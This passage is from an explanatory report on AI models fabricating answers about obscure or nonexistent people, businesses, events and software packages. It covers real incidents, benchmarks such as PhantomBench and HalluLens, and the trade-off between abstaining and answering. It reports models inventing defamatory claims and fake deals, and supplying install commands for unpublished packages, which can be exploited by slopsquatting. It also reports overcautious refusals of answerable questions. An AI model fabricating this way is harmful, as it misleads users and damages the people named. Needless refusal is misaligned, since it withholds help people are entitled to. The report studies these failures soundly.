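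The court's reasoning shows why victims struggle to correct such errors. When an ordinary search result leads to a false page, the victim can sue the page's publisher or ask for a correction. In the Munich case, the summary contained claims that appeared in none of the search results. According to a press report quoted by Currier, who blogs about copyright, the court concluded that only Google could correct them. If Wolf River's account is right, it is in the same position, because the attorney general's announcement already named the correct companies.

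### Pizza deals and a cancelled festival

In 2025, customers of Stefanina's, a family-owned pizzeria in Wentzville, Missouri, began asking for specials that it didn't offer. PMQ, a trade magazine for pizzerias, reports that Google's AI had advertised at least two nonexistent deals. Some customers became angry when the manager, Eva Gannon, refused to honor the deals. The restaurant publicly asked customers not to rely on Google's AI for its specials, according to the local television station First Alert 4 (*Please do not use Google AI to find out our specials*, 2025).

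Stefanina's is not especially obscure, since MapQuest's *Stefanina's Italian Restaurant* shows 131 Yelp reviews. But reviewers mostly write about the food and service, and this week's specials may appear on few pages or none.

The deals in the summary could also have come from another business, since MapQuest's *Stefanina's Pizzeria* describes a chain with the same name in three nearby towns. Without knowing which pages Google's system used, an outsider can't tell whether it took the deals from elsewhere, found expired ones or made them up.

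Something similar happened in the Romanian village of Jurilovca on the weekend of September 5–6, 2026, when more than ten coaches and many private cars brought visitors to its fish soup festival, which wasn't taking place. The local authorities had announced in advance that it wouldn't be held, according to Adevărul's *Peste 10 autocare cu turiști au ajuns la Jurilovca pentru un festival* (2026). Estimates of the crowd range from hundreds (Tescan, *Sute de oameni au ajuns în Jurilovca pentru un festival*, 2026) to thousands (Europa FM, *Tulcea*, 2026).

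The mayor, Eugen Ion, wrote on Facebook that people had relied on social media and ChatGPT. He also asked ChatGPT and got a false answer, though reports of it differ. In Tescan's headline, he says ChatGPT answered that the festival was that weekend. Europa FM reports that ChatGPT gave the dates as September 4–5, 2025, and describes these as the previous year's festival dates. But Adevărul and the national news agency, Agerpres (2026), report that the village suspended the festival in 2025. September 4 and 5 fell on a Thursday and Friday in 2025 and on a Friday and Saturday in 2026, so the year in Europa FM's report may be a mistake.

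ChatGPT may not have invented the event. PCWPlus' *Rengeteg turista jelent meg egy, a ChatGPT által meghirdetett halfesztiválon* reports that travel agencies had been advertising it since early summer, some for late August and others for early September, and that the village had persuaded only some of them to stop. Antena 3 CNN's *Sute de turiști s-au dus în weekend la un festival* (2026) reports that the false news started on social media and that ChatGPT then confirmed it. If ChatGPT was repeating these claims, the problem was the large amount of false text, which the agencies could have corrected.

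The same agencies may have sold seats on the coaches, so it is unclear how many visitors came because of ChatGPT. Digi24's *Primarul din Jurilovca explică ce a făcut când s-a trezit cu turiștii* (2026) reports that many of them stayed in the village even though there was no festival.

Much of this detail is missing from the incident's database entry. OECD's *AI-Generated Misinformation Leads Tourists to Nonexistent Festival in Romania* is part of a public monitor of AI incidents. Its summary, labelled "AI generated", names ChatGPT "and other AI systems" as the cause and doesn't mention the travel agencies. Someone counting entries in the monitor would record this as a straightforward case of AI misinformation.

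### Who notices, and who complains

These incidents show that false answers can drive away a company's customers and send people on wasted journeys. We can't calculate a fabrication rate from them, because nobody knows how many people asked similar questions and got accurate or harmless answers. PPC Land counted at least six American defamation lawsuits over AI output in about two years, but that number depends on who discovered a false statement and could afford to sue.

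These reports also don't show that obscure people are at greater risk than famous ones, because well-known people have brought similar complaints. The conservative activist Robby Starbuck sued Google over false statements by its AI, and Google failed to have the case dismissed in July 2026, according to Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026). Lambert's *Defamation in the AI Age* describes an earlier suit by Mark Walters, an American radio host, after ChatGPT told a journalist that he was accused of embezzling money from a foundation. noyb filed its first complaint against OpenAI in 2024 on behalf of a public figure whose birthday ChatGPT repeatedly got wrong, according to Reuters' *OpenAI's ChatGPT targeted in Austrian privacy complaint* (2024).

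Famous people may appear in incident reports more often simply because more people ask about them. Suppose users ask about a celebrity 100,000 times and 1% of the answers contain a false accusation, while they ask about an unknown person ten times and 20% of the answers contain one. That makes 1,000 answers with false accusations about the celebrity and two about the unknown person, although an answer about the unknown person is 20 times as likely to contain one.

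Famous people also have more chances to find out about false claims. Walters's case began with a journalist's question, whereas Holmen had to ask about himself. A private person's name is more likely to come up when an employer or landlord checks an applicant, and they may read a false accusation and choose someone else without explaining why. Wolf River might never have known why its customers were leaving if its sales staff hadn't asked.

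Even victims who find out may leave no public record. Wolf River's own general counsel signed its complaint, noyb represented Holmen, and a local television station covered the pizzeria's story, but many private people and small businesses have no such help.

News coverage can also overrepresent obscure subjects. A false claim that someone was convicted of murder makes a better story when the victim is an ordinary father, and a village overrun by tourists is more newsworthy than a wrong date for a major festival. Journalists may therefore report some errors because the subject is little known and ignore comparable ones about celebrities. Nobody has measured how strong these opposing biases are, so the proportion of obscure people among reported victims can't be used to estimate their relative risk.

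## Questions about things that do not exist

A presupposing question assumes that its subject exists. For example, asking a chatbot for the dates of a village festival presupposes that the festival is happening. Researchers can measure how models handle such questions by asking about things they have made up. Models have had no exposure to a made-up name, so any substantive account of it is a fabrication, and researchers need no reference answer.

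### Making up the names

Jung and Gonen built PhantomBench, the largest test of this kind, in three steps:

1. They recombined parts of real names. For technical terms, they blended words and then replaced half the words in a real term. "Enteric" and "macromolecule" became "entermolecule", which turned "nuclear chemistry" into "entermolecule chemistry". For events, works and places, they joined a phrase that recurs in real names, such as "Battle for", to a rarer one, such as "Wagner".
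2. They searched for each name in a version of Dolma, the OLMo training text, with 2.6 trillion tokens. They discarded every name that appeared even once, which removed 31,001 of 109,573 candidates. After they thinned out overused patterns, 62,411 names remained.
3. They asked models whether each thing exists, what it means, when it happened or originated, and where. Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, judged whether each reply abstained. The fabrication rate is the share of replies that did not.

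A name can be missing from Dolma and still belong to something real, since Dolma's text ends in 2023. When Jung and Gonen gave Gemini a search tool, it flagged 4.6% of a sample of 2,260 names as real. Removing these names changed each fabrication rate by at most about one percentage point.

Even if a model has never seen an invented name as a whole, it may have seen parts of it. "Melbourne Screams Short Film Festival" includes a real city's name and words that appear in many festival names. Models fabricated somewhat more often about names that closely resembled real ones, although the correlation was only about 0.2.

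*HalluLens* tests language models with two sets of made-up names. For the first, the researchers mixed parts of real names to create 8,000 animals, plants, bacteria and medicines, such as the animal *Penapis lusitanica*, and checked them against databases of real ones. For the second, they had language models invent 1,950 businesses, events and products, then searched the web to check that none existed. GPT-4o treated 66% of the mixed names as real but only 19% of the invented businesses, events and products. This may be because most real species have unfamiliar Latin names, so a made-up one doesn't stand out.

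### Questions that take existence for granted

Six open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters answered questions about all 62,411 names in PhantomBench. When asked directly whether a made-up thing exists, they said yes in 16.2% of cases on average. They invented a meaning in 33.4% of cases, a place in 28.7% and a date in 22.0%. Across the four kinds of question, the rates ranged from 7.3% for Llama 3.1 8B to 73.3% for Gemma 3 12B.

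Jung and Gonen conclude that models are more likely to fabricate once a question presupposes that the thing exists. But a question about a date presupposes this at least as strongly as a question about a meaning, and it led to fewer fabrications. Gemma 3 also accounts for much of the difference between questions about dates and questions about existence. The other five models averaged 11% on dates and 10% on existence. Llama 3.1 8B gave dates for only 1.4% of the made-up things, although it accepted 10.0% as real when asked directly.

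Models probably also invent answers more often when the answers are easy to make up. Jung and Gonen suggest that questions about meaning or use allow a wider range of plausible answers than questions about a date. A model can also guess a meaning, but not a date, from the parts of a name such as "hemophilia lymphoma".

*Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions* (2026) gives clearer evidence about presupposition because it varies how strongly the wording takes a claim for granted. Without reasoning, GPT-OSS 20B, an open model from OpenAI, handled 72.7% of false claims correctly in the most neutral of five wordings and 15.5% in the most presupposing. Between the same two wordings, Qwen 3 8B's accuracy fell from 74.7% to 36.5% without reasoning and from 80.0% to 55.2% with it. The paper tested false claims rather than made-up names, but a user who asks about a nonexistent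 festival also assumes something false.

### Larger and newer models

Jung and Gonen tested 23 models in all, most of them on smaller sets of names. The table compares the direct question about existence with the average for the other three kinds of question. It gives equal weight to technical terms and to named events, works and places.

| Model | Replied that the thing exists | Fabricated a meaning, date or place |
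|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 14B | 3.4% | 8.2% |
| Qwen 3 32B | 5.9% | 22.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 10.9% | 7.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 9.4% | 25.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.9% | 28.6% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 7.7% | 19.1% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 7.7% | 25.9% |
| GPT-OSS 20B, low reasoning | 4.4% | 63.4% |

In the Qwen 3 family, fabrication fell as models grew from 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, then rose sharply at 32 billion. The larger Llama model also fabricated far more than the smaller one. In both families, answers to the direct question changed little with model size. The larger models were about as good as the smaller ones at flagging a made-up name when the question invited doubt, but were more likely to answer when it did not.

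Size may not be the cause of the rise in Llama, because the two models come from different releases. *HalluLens* tested more Llama models and found that the largest, Llama 3.1 405B, accepted made-up names least often, at 6.9%. The rate for the 70-billion-parameter models was 24.0% in version 3.1 and 40.8% in version 3.3. Changes in training between releases can therefore matter as much as a large change in size.

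Newer models aren't consistently better either. Gemini 3.5 Flash improved on 2.5 Flash overall, but 3.6 Flash lost much of that gain, fabricating more than 3.5 Flash in seven of the eight combinations of question and type of name.

GPT-OSS 20B has the largest gap between the two columns. It almost always expressed doubt about a made-up name when asked directly, but it answered most of the questions that presupposed the name was real. Jung and Gonen report that the model fabricated less with medium reasoning than with low. But the rates count only finished replies, and with medium reasoning the model often ran out of space before it answered. It finished only about a quarter of its replies about where made-up terms came from.

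Training a model on a specialist field doesn't reliably reduce fabrication. When asked about made-up medical terms, MedGemma, a medical version of the small Gemma 3 4B, fabricated in 47% of replies, compared with 90% for the general model. But BioMistral, a biomedical version of Mistral 7B, fabricated in 76% of replies, compared with 67% for the original. On made-up legal terms, the legal model SaulLM fabricated in 90% of replies, compared with 64% for its base model.

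The only proprietary models in PhantomBench are Google's. Broader tests suggest that some other developers have made progress with questions based on a mistake. BullshitBench, as described by Arena, a site that compares AI models, puts 100 nonsensical questions about subjects such as law and physics to more than 80 models. According to The Stack's *Claude is much better at calling bull on nonsense prompts*, models from every company accepted at least half of such questions until the second half of 2025, when Claude models began to challenge more than 70%. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of an Anthropic system card, reports that Claude Mythos Preview rejected 80.0% of false premises, compared with 56.7% for the smaller Haiku 4.5. False premises include much more than made-up names, so these rates aren't comparable with PhantomBench's.

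Web search also helps. Jung and Gonen noticed that commercial chatbots often abstain when a search for a made-up name finds nothing.

### Software packages that nobody published

Programmers often ask a model for code that uses a particular package, which is a published bundle of ready-made code. If the package doesn't exist, the model may still give a command to install it. In a technique called slopsquatting, an attacker registers the invented name so that the command installs malicious code on the programmer's computer.

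In *Refusing the Impossible*, Dasu, Kundu and Tan (2026) gave 17 open models 270 requests, nearly all designed to be impossible to fulfill as written. Some named packages or features that don't exist, and others asked for something mathematicians have proved impossible. The models wrote code with no real basis for 54% of the requests and refused 31%. Most of the remaining replies were sound, such as those in which the model corrected a misspelled name.

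In one request, a programmer on a deadline wanted to use "dotenv-vault-lite", a nonexistent JavaScript package. Sixteen of the 17 models answered as if the package existed. DeepSeek-V3.2, the largest model tested at 671 billion parameters, supplied an install command, a list of options and a security tip.

Larger models were much better at recognizing theoretical impossibilities. The rate of baseless code fell from 84% for models with up to 7 billion parameters to 32% for those with at least 80 billion. For nonexistent packages and features, it fell only from 88% to 61%. This is probably because textbooks explain why certain algorithms are impossible, but no text states that dotenv-vault-lite doesn't exist. A model can only infer this from a lack of information, which it would also have for an obscure real package.

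Models fabricated in 94% of replies about made-up JavaScript packages, compared with 63% for Python and 33% for Java. When a request contained a misspelled real name, only 14% of replies included baseless code, probably because the models recognized the name the user meant. Each of these categories contains at most 20 requests, so the exact rates are uncertain.

The wording of a request also mattered. Models produced baseless code 63–64% of the time when a request presented the task as routine, such as writing an example for internal documentation or modernizing a service. The rate was 43–44% when the request was a casual question or came from someone learning the language. Requests that mentioned a deadline or a superior's request gave rates in between, so pressure doesn't seem to explain the difference. Dasu and colleagues suggest that models are more compliant when a task sounds already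 approved.

This evidence is weaker than a direct comparison because each request appeared in only one wording. The routine requests may have been harder for other reasons, although adjusting for the type of request didn't change the order. The 95% confidence interval for the gap between documentation requests and the two kinds of question runs from 8 to 34 percentage points. The rates also cover all 270 requests, including those for impossible algorithms.

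In a smaller test reported in *Names Can Hurt* (2026), a coding model received ten requests that named fabricated packages and used only one of those names. In six cases it substituted real packages. In the other three it used a similar name that the researchers also treated as suspect, such as "fastyaml" for "fastyamlparser". Ten requests are too few for a reliable rate, but they show that a model can avoid the fabricated name in a request and still invent another, so evaluators should check every package in a reply.

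### Made-up names as a substitute for rare ones

A model's responses to made-up names would be especially useful if they predicted how it treats obscure real things, for which reliable reference answers are hard to find. To test this, Jung and Gonen asked eight models the same questions about made-up names, rare real names (at most 15 occurrences in Dolma) and common real names (at least 500). Across 64 combinations of model, question and type of name, abstention rates for made-up names correlated at 0.78 with those for rare names and 0.31 with those for common names.

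The models also abstained in similar ways for made-up and rare names. Jung and Gonen sorted abstentions into five kinds, such as admitting uncertainty or suggesting that the user meant a similar name. For the typical model, 9% of the abstentions on made-up names would have to change kind to match the mix for rare names, compared with 43% to match the mix for common names.

General caution can explain part of the correlation, because a model that abstains readily will do so for both made-up and rare names. But it can't easily explain why the correlation with common names is so much weaker, so the result is good evidence that models respond to rare and made-up names in related ways.

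However, a correlation doesn't show that the rates are equal, and the comparison covers whether models answered, not whether they were right. In the first section's formula, the share of questions a model cannot answer is 100% for made-up names, so the fabrication rate measures only the model's tendency to answer anyway. For a rare real name, some of the model's answers may be correct.

Language models are correct less often about obscure subjects. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) grouped answers from Llama 3 8B by the page views of their subjects. In the least-viewed group, 5% of answers were correct, 1% were errors based on something the model associated with the subject, and 94% were errors with no such basis. In the most-viewed group, the figures were 52%, 14% and 34%. A made-up name is therefore a reasonable substitute for the most obscure subjects in that study, but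 not for subjects a model has learned a little about.

Partial knowledge can also make a model more willing to answer. *HalluLens* grouped its invented businesses and events by how often the name of their supposed location appears in books. Models accepted the inventions more often when the place had a moderate number of mentions than when it had many or few. The paper suggests, without testing it directly, that models recognize their ignorance of obscure places and know enough about famous ones to spot an invention. If so, a model might invent more about a somewhat obscure town than about a made-up one.

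Questions about made-up subjects can't test for some of the errors that models make about real ones. *Popular but Wrong* (2025) found that when models named the wrong person or thing, their answer was more popular than the correct one in about 40–70% of cases. A made-up film has no true director, so a question about it can't measure how often models name a more famous director instead of the right one.

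Neither benchmark includes questions about made-up people. For privacy reasons, Jung and Gonen removed names likely to belong to people, and made-up personal names would be hard to use anyway because real people probably have them. The correlation of 0.78 therefore comes from technical terms, events, works and places. It may not hold for private individuals, who may share their names with better-known people.

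### What counts as a good abstention

A model could get a perfect score on made-up names by declining every question. In PhantomBench, the models that abstained most on made-up names (Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Qwen 3 8B) also tended to abstain more on common real ones. *HalluLens* makes this trade-off easier to see because it also includes questions based on Wikipedia, which the models had almost certainly trained on.

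| Model | Accepted made-up names | Declined Wikipedia questions | Answered Wikipedia questions correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 6.9% | 56.8% | 31.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 13.2% | 83.1% | 8.7% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 36.9% | 56.7% | 19.0% |
| GPT-4o | 42.3% | 4.1% | 52.6% |
| Mistral Nemo | 83.5% | 1.1% | 24.2% |

Caution explains much of the difference between models, but not all of it. Llama 3.1 405B and Claude 3 Sonnet declined the same share of Wikipedia questions, yet Claude accepted over five times as many made-up names. GPT-4o declined only slightly more Wikipedia questions than Mistral Nemo but accepted half as many made-up names. Some refusals to answer Wikipedia questions were also appropriate, because a model doesn't store everything in its training text.

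Occasionally a model has a low rate of invention without recognizing made-up names. Two Gemma 2 models received a perfect score on made-up medicines because they refused to give information about any medicines.

A model's caution can also vary between tests. Robertson and colleagues found that GPT-OSS 20B declined 56% of their questions about real subjects, a rate they consider too high for the model to be useful. In PhantomBench, the same model with low reasoning answered most questions that presupposed a made-up subject was real. The two tests used different prompts, and the wording of a question can greatly change how a model responds.

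In the programming test, the models hardly ever refused a reasonable request. Dasu and colleagues included 91 tasks that were possible, often created by replacing a made-up package with a real one, and only one of 1,547 replies was a mistaken refusal. But the real packages were probably well known, so the result doesn't show whether a model that rejects made-up packages would also reject real ones that few people use.

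Even a reply that abstains can contain fabrications. For example, Qwen 3 8B correctly replied that the "Delta Air train crash" was not a well-documented event, but then invented an incident in which a derailment near Atlanta's airport grounded a Delta plane. Jung and Gonen examined 64 abstentions by hand and found false claims in 11 (17%). If this share applied to Llama 3.1 8B, about 23% of its replies would contain a fabrication, rather than the reported 7.3%. This is only a rough illustration, because the sample is small and covers several models, but it shows that the measure can understate how often models that abstain a lot fabricate.

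In 19% of the cases that Dasu and colleagues counted as hallucinations, the model warned that the package might not exist or the task might be impossible, then wrote the code anyway. They didn't count the warning as a refusal because the user still received code with no real basis.

A model may also describe a similar real thing without mentioning the switch. Asked about the made-up term "deathinducing excitation", for example, it may describe the real "death-inducing signaling complex". PhantomBench would count even an entirely accurate description of the complex as a fabrication. Jung and Gonen estimate that replies using a slightly altered name that appears in Dolma raise the average fabrication rate by at most 0.45 percentage points. They couldn't reliably count cases where the model switched to a clearly different name. A user who doesn't notice the switch could conclude that the made-up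 term is real.

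## Asking models what they know

When a model answers a question about an obscure person, the user usually can't tell whether it recalled a fact or made one up. The user can ask the model whether it knows the person or how sure it is, or ask the same question several times and check whether the answers agree. Neither method needs a reference answer, so people can use both for private individuals and small businesses that no database covers.

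### Early tests of self-assessment

Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, tested Anthropic models with up to 52 billion parameters. The largest model was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions, but not in every format. When the researchers replaced the last option with "none of the above", the closest thing to abstaining in a multiple-choice test, the model chose it too rarely, and its accuracy and calibration fell.

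The researchers then had models answer questions in their own words and judge whether each answer was true. When the prompt contained no worked examples, the models' probabilities stayed close to 50%. With 20 examples, they were reasonably well calibrated, and the answers that the largest model rated as probably true were correct much more often than its answers overall. Answers from small models were easier for models of every size to judge than answers from large ones. A model may also be overconfident about its own answers, because an answer that seemed plausible when the model wrote it can seem just as plausible when the model judges it.

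A model can also estimate its chance of success before it answers. Kadavath and colleagues sampled 30 answers to each of many trivia questions and trained the model to predict what share would be correct. Its predictions were well calibrated on new trivia questions. For a random pair of questions, one that the model usually answered correctly and one that it usually didn't, it gave the first a higher prediction about 86% of the time (chance is 50%). When the task changed to filling in a missing word in a story, that figure fell to 61%, and the model greatly underestimated how often it would be right.

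When researchers asked a model an obscure question about which state's rodeo hall of fame dates from 2013, its estimated chance of answering correctly was 18%. The estimate rose to 78% when the prompt included a Wikipedia article about the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame, although the researchers had trained the model only on questions without articles.

Such predictions might reflect how hard a question is for any model rather than what this model has stored. To separate the two, the researchers compared two models of the same size trained on different text. On 650 questions that only model A answered correctly, A's average prediction was 46% and B's was 41%. On 826 questions that only B answered correctly, B's average was 48% and A's was 41%. If the predictions reflected only general difficulty, neither model would have been more confident than the other on the questions only it answered correctly.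 The gap of about six points is evidence of some self-knowledge, but not much. These questions were probably near the limit of what both models knew, which would also keep the gap small.

Most of these results come from probabilities that researchers read from the model, whereas a chatbot user sees only words. Kadavath and colleagues also trained models to state their confidence as a percentage, but dropped the approach after seeing no major gains in early experiments.

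A model's claims about what it knows can also contradict its answers. In one example from *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (2026), a model correctly named lignite as the coal that is brown and fibrous, but when "Do you know the answer?" came before the question, it said it didn't know. In another, the model said it didn't know when asked the question directly, but gave a detailed, false answer when asked whether it knew. Further training made the replies consistent in both cases. Two examples can't show how common such contradictions are.

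*Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2023) tested whether models recognize questions that have no definite answer. GPT-4 scored 75.5% on a sample of 100 questions, and people scored 84.9%. Li and Shi cite the paper as evidence that self-assessment gets worse near the limits of a model's knowledge. But its unanswerable questions are debated, subjective or speculative, and a model can often recognize them from their wording. A question about where someone earned a doctorate has a definite answer, and nothing in its wording shows whether the model has stored it.

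### Choosing the name a model knows better

Li and Shi asked models to assess their own knowledge of named people and things, including very obscure ones. They arranged 400 real names and 30 invented ones in 3,350 pairs, then asked GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro which name in each pair they knew more specific, verifiable facts about. The models could also answer that they knew both equally well or recognized neither. When the researchers repeated 335 of the pairs with the two names in reverse order, 85–90% of the answers stayed the same.

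The researchers turned each model's choices into a ranking with a Bradley–Terry model, a standard method for rating competitors from the results of their matches. It gives each name a strength, *s*, such that

chance that the model chooses name *i* over name *j* = *s*ᵢ / (*s*ᵢ + *s*ⱼ)

A name with twice another's strength should win two-thirds of the comparisons between them. The version that Li and Shi used also allows for ties but leaves out replies of "neither", so the rankings ignore the replies that most clearly indicate ignorance.

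The combined ranking from all three models had a correlation of about 0.83 with how widely the 36 models in the main study recognized each name. The rankings from the three companies' models also correlated with one another at about 0.90. But among names that a model had shown it knew, its ranking was almost unrelated to how well it had described them, with correlations between −0.09 and 0.04.

Li and Shi conclude that the models were estimating how famous each name was, not inspecting their own knowledge. If a model can recall a lot about a minor poet but little about a well-known politician, it would choose the poet by inspecting its knowledge but the politician by estimating fame. Models trained on similar text would estimate fame similarly, so their rankings would agree even where their knowledge differed.

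The evidence for this conclusion is weaker than the contrast between 0.83 and zero suggests. Each model's ranking correlated with general recognition at only 0.53 to 0.61. Averaging three rankings that agree with one another at 0.90 could give a correlation of only about 0.59, so the 0.83 figure probably uses a different measure of recognition. The near-zero correlations depend on a score that measures how much of a reference answer the model covered in a single reply. Li and Shi warn against using that score to compare depth of knowledge between names, because some reference answers are harder to cover than others. Models trained on similar text also probably know similar things, so their rankings would agree even if each model reported its own knowledge accurately.

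For predicting fabrication, it matters more whether a model can tell a name it knows from one it doesn't. When shown one of each, the three models chose the name they knew 63–74% of the time and the other name 9–14% of the time. They abstained in most of the remaining cases. Fame could explain much of this success, since the name a model knows is usually the more famous one.

In 109 cases across the three models, the model knew the less famous name in a pair but not the more famous one. A model that judged only by fame would have chosen the more famous name, but the models did so in at most 9% of cases. GPT-5.5 chose the name it knew in 65% of these pairs, and the other two models did so in 36%. Otherwise they mostly abstained. The sample is small, but it suggests that self-reports reflect both fame and knowledge.

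A model can identify made-up names just by estimating fame, because such names have neither fame nor stored facts behind them. In 684 comparisons between an invented name and one that the model knew, a model chose the invented name only once. When both names were invented, the models replied "neither" in 95–100% of cases. Being able to reply "neither" probably helped, since models also express more doubt when asked directly whether something exists than when a question presupposes it. Self-reports are likely to be less reliable for names that appear often in a model's training data but with little information about them, such as those found mainly in long author lists.

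### Comparing repeated answers

A model that has stored a fact will usually give the same answer each time it is asked, while one that is guessing may not. When a chatbot was asked three times for Adam Kalai's birthday, it gave three different wrong dates. Even a user who didn't know the right date could have seen from the inconsistency that the chatbot was probably guessing.

Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar developed this idea into a measure called semantic entropy. The method samples several answers and groups those with the same meaning, so that "Leeds" and "the University of Leeds" count as one answer. In its simplest form, the measure is

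H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

where pᵢ is the share of answers in group *i*. H is zero when all the answers agree, and it rises as they spread over more groups.

Suppose that a little-known chemist took her doctorate at Leeds, and a user asks three models ten times each where she took it.

| | Answers | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Model that has stored the fact | Leeds 9, York 1 | 0.47 bits |
| Model that guesses differently each time | Leeds 4, York 3, Bristol 2, Durham 1 | 1.85 bits |
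| Model that repeats one wrong answer | York 10 | 0 bits |

The measure correctly flags the second model but rates the third as more reliable than the first. Disagreement is a sign that a model is guessing, but answers that agree can still be false.

A model can repeat a false answer if one wrong association is much stronger than the others. GPT-4's claim that Josef Kittler took his doctorate at the University of Surrey may be an example, since Kittler spent much of his career there. Five guesses at a birthday would almost never agree if a model spread them evenly over the year, but if each guess had an 80% chance of being the same wrong date, all five would be that date about a third of the time.

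A model can give the same answer every time a user repeats a question, even if it hasn't stored the fact. This happens when developers set it to always choose the most probable word. A model may also repeat an earlier answer that is still in the conversation, so each attempt should start in a new one. Different answers don't always mean the model is inventing them, because some questions have several correct answers. A model asked to name one paper by a prolific researcher could give ten different real ones.

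Users can check an academic reference by asking the model for a detail it hasn't yet given. In 2023, Agrawal and colleagues asked models, in separate conversations, who wrote the papers the models had cited. If a model names Chen and Patel the first time, Novak the second and García the third, it has probably invented the paper. This can work better than asking whether the paper exists, because a model can answer "yes" every time without recalling anything about the paper.

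The check can still fail when an invented title resembles a real one. GPT-4.1 cited a nonexistent review of generative adversarial networks and gave it almost the same authors as a famous article. If it named those authors every time, the reference would pass.

Kadavath and colleagues showed the model five of its own answers and asked whether one of them was correct, rather than measuring disagreement. This made the model much better at judging short answers, but helped less with long ones. Any consistency check has a similar problem with biographies, because two versions may mention different facts without contradicting each other.

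Asking a second model helps only if the two don't make the same mistakes. Li found that models derived from one another give the same wrong answers about rare facts often enough to reveal their shared origin. Agreement between two versions of one company's model is therefore weaker evidence that an answer is right than agreement between unrelated models. Even unrelated models may have learned the same false claim from the web.

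### Wrong answers and abstentions in current models

Few users ask a question ten times, so it matters how often models abstain on their own. Recent figures come from two tests, 100Q-Hard and AA-Omniscience. *Honesty & Hallucinations* summarizes Anthropic's results on 100Q-Hard, its internal set of difficult factual questions. AA-Omniscience tests specialist knowledge. Jackson and colleagues report results on the original version, and Artificial Analysis launched a revised version, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, in October 2026.

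Some values in the table below are calculated from the published figures. For the two Fable models, the number of wrong answers follows from the net score, which is correct answers minus wrong ones. The limits for Gemini 4 Argon follow from its hallucination rate and the three highest net scores, all of which belong to versions of Claude Fable 5.2.

| Model | Test | Correct | Wrong | Abstained or partly right | Wrong, out of questions not answered correctly |
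|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 100Q-Hard | 60% | 27% | 13% | 68% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | AA-Omniscience | 67% | 24% | 9% | 73% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | AA-Omniscience v1.1 | 79% | 12% | 9% | 57% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | AA-Omniscience v1.1 | at most 66% | less than 5% | at least 32% | 4% |

Claude Fable 5.2 answered more questions correctly than Fable 5.1 and gave about half as many wrong answers. Both models left about 9% of questions unanswered or partly answered, so the drop in wrong answers didn't come from abstaining more. The revised test isn't easier, since Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy and most models score lower on it. Models did about equally well on its public and private questions, so leaked questions probably don't explain the high scores.

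When Claude Fable 5.2 lacked a correct answer, it still gave a wrong one more than half the time. According to *Behold Mythos!* (2026), Claude Fable 5, an earlier model in the series, ranked first for accuracy on the original test but only 15th for avoiding wrong answers when it lacked a correct one.

When Gemini 4 Argon didn't answer correctly, it nearly always abstained or gave a partly right answer. According to Jackson and colleagues, the lowest rate of wrong answers on questions a model didn't answer correctly was 17% earlier in 2026, for Grok 4.20. For every 100 questions, Gemini 4 Argon would give at least 13 fewer correct answers than Claude Fable 5.2 and at least seven fewer wrong ones.

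A model can have a low rate in the last column without knowing much. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, had a rate of 8% on the revised test, and the even smaller MiniCPM5-1B had the lowest rate on the original, at 1%. Models this small can store few specialist facts, so these two must have abstained on most of the questions.

None of these tests sorts questions by obscurity, so the rates can't be applied directly to little-known people. On the hardest tiers of Li's test, the comparable rate for Claude models was about 11%, far below the Claude rates in the table. The models and prompts were different, which may explain the gap. A model may also notice an unfamiliar name more easily than a missing detail about a familiar specialist subject.

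### Whether reasoning makes models abstain less

Developers often train models to reason by rewarding correct final answers to math and programming problems. Nearly all of those problems have an answer, so the training does little to encourage abstaining. Experiments by Kang and colleagues showed that a model learns to guess when abstaining is penalized as heavily as a wrong answer.

The most direct evidence comes from AbstentionBench (Kirichenko et al., 2025), where reasoning training made models 24% worse at abstaining on average. Its questions include some with false premises, missing information or no known answer, so the result may not apply to answerable questions about obscure subjects.

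A model trained to reason can still decline to answer. OpenAI's o4-mini and gpt-5-thinking-mini both reason before they reply, but only gpt-5-thinking-mini abstained often on SimpleQA. Other parts of training must account for most of that difference.

Giving a trained model more time to reason seems to make little difference. On AA-Omniscience v1.1, Claude Fable 5.2's accuracy rose from 77% at its "high" reasoning setting to 79% at its maximum. The net scores imply that wrong answers fell from about 13% to 12%, and abstentions and partly right answers together fell from about 10% to 9%.

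### Correct answers lost to caution

A model can avoid some wrong answers by abstaining when its confidence falls below a threshold. Unless its confidence perfectly separates correct answers from wrong ones, any threshold strict enough to remove most of the wrong answers also removes some correct ones.

In Kadavath and colleagues' trivia tests, the model's predictions ranked a question it could answer above one it could not 86% of the time. If the predictions for the two groups followed bell curves of equal width, a threshold that blocked 90% of the wrong answers would also block about 39% of the correct ones. On the missing-word task, where the predictions ranked such pairs correctly 61% of the time, a threshold that blocked the same share of wrong answers would block about 82% of the correct ones. The share of correct answers lost therefore depends heavily on how well a model can predict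 which questions it can answer.

Two recent Claude models show a similar trade-off. Anthropic reports that when answering factual questions without search, Claude Mythos 5.1 abstains less often than Mythos 5 and gives more correct and more wrong answers. Its net score is slightly lower, so the number of wrong answers must have risen slightly more than the number of correct ones. If the two models know about the same amount, slightly fewer than half of the extra answers were right. That might be acceptable in a quiz, but not for an employer checking a job applicant, because the harm from a false accusation can far outweigh the benefit of a correct detail.

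Li estimates that training models to refuse can make them decline tens of percentage points' worth of questions they could otherwise answer. To measure this loss directly, researchers would have to make a model answer the questions it had declined and count how many it got right.

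## Signals of unfamiliarity inside the model

Users see only a model's replies, but researchers who run a model themselves can also examine the numbers it computes before it replies. A consistent difference in those numbers between names that were common in its training data and names that were rare would be a familiarity signal. Researchers could use it to flag questions that the model is likely to answer with invented details.

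### Reading and changing activations

A language model represents each piece of text as a list of numbers, called activations, which it updates layer by layer. In Gemma-4-12B, a Google model with 12 billion parameters, each list contains 3,840 numbers.

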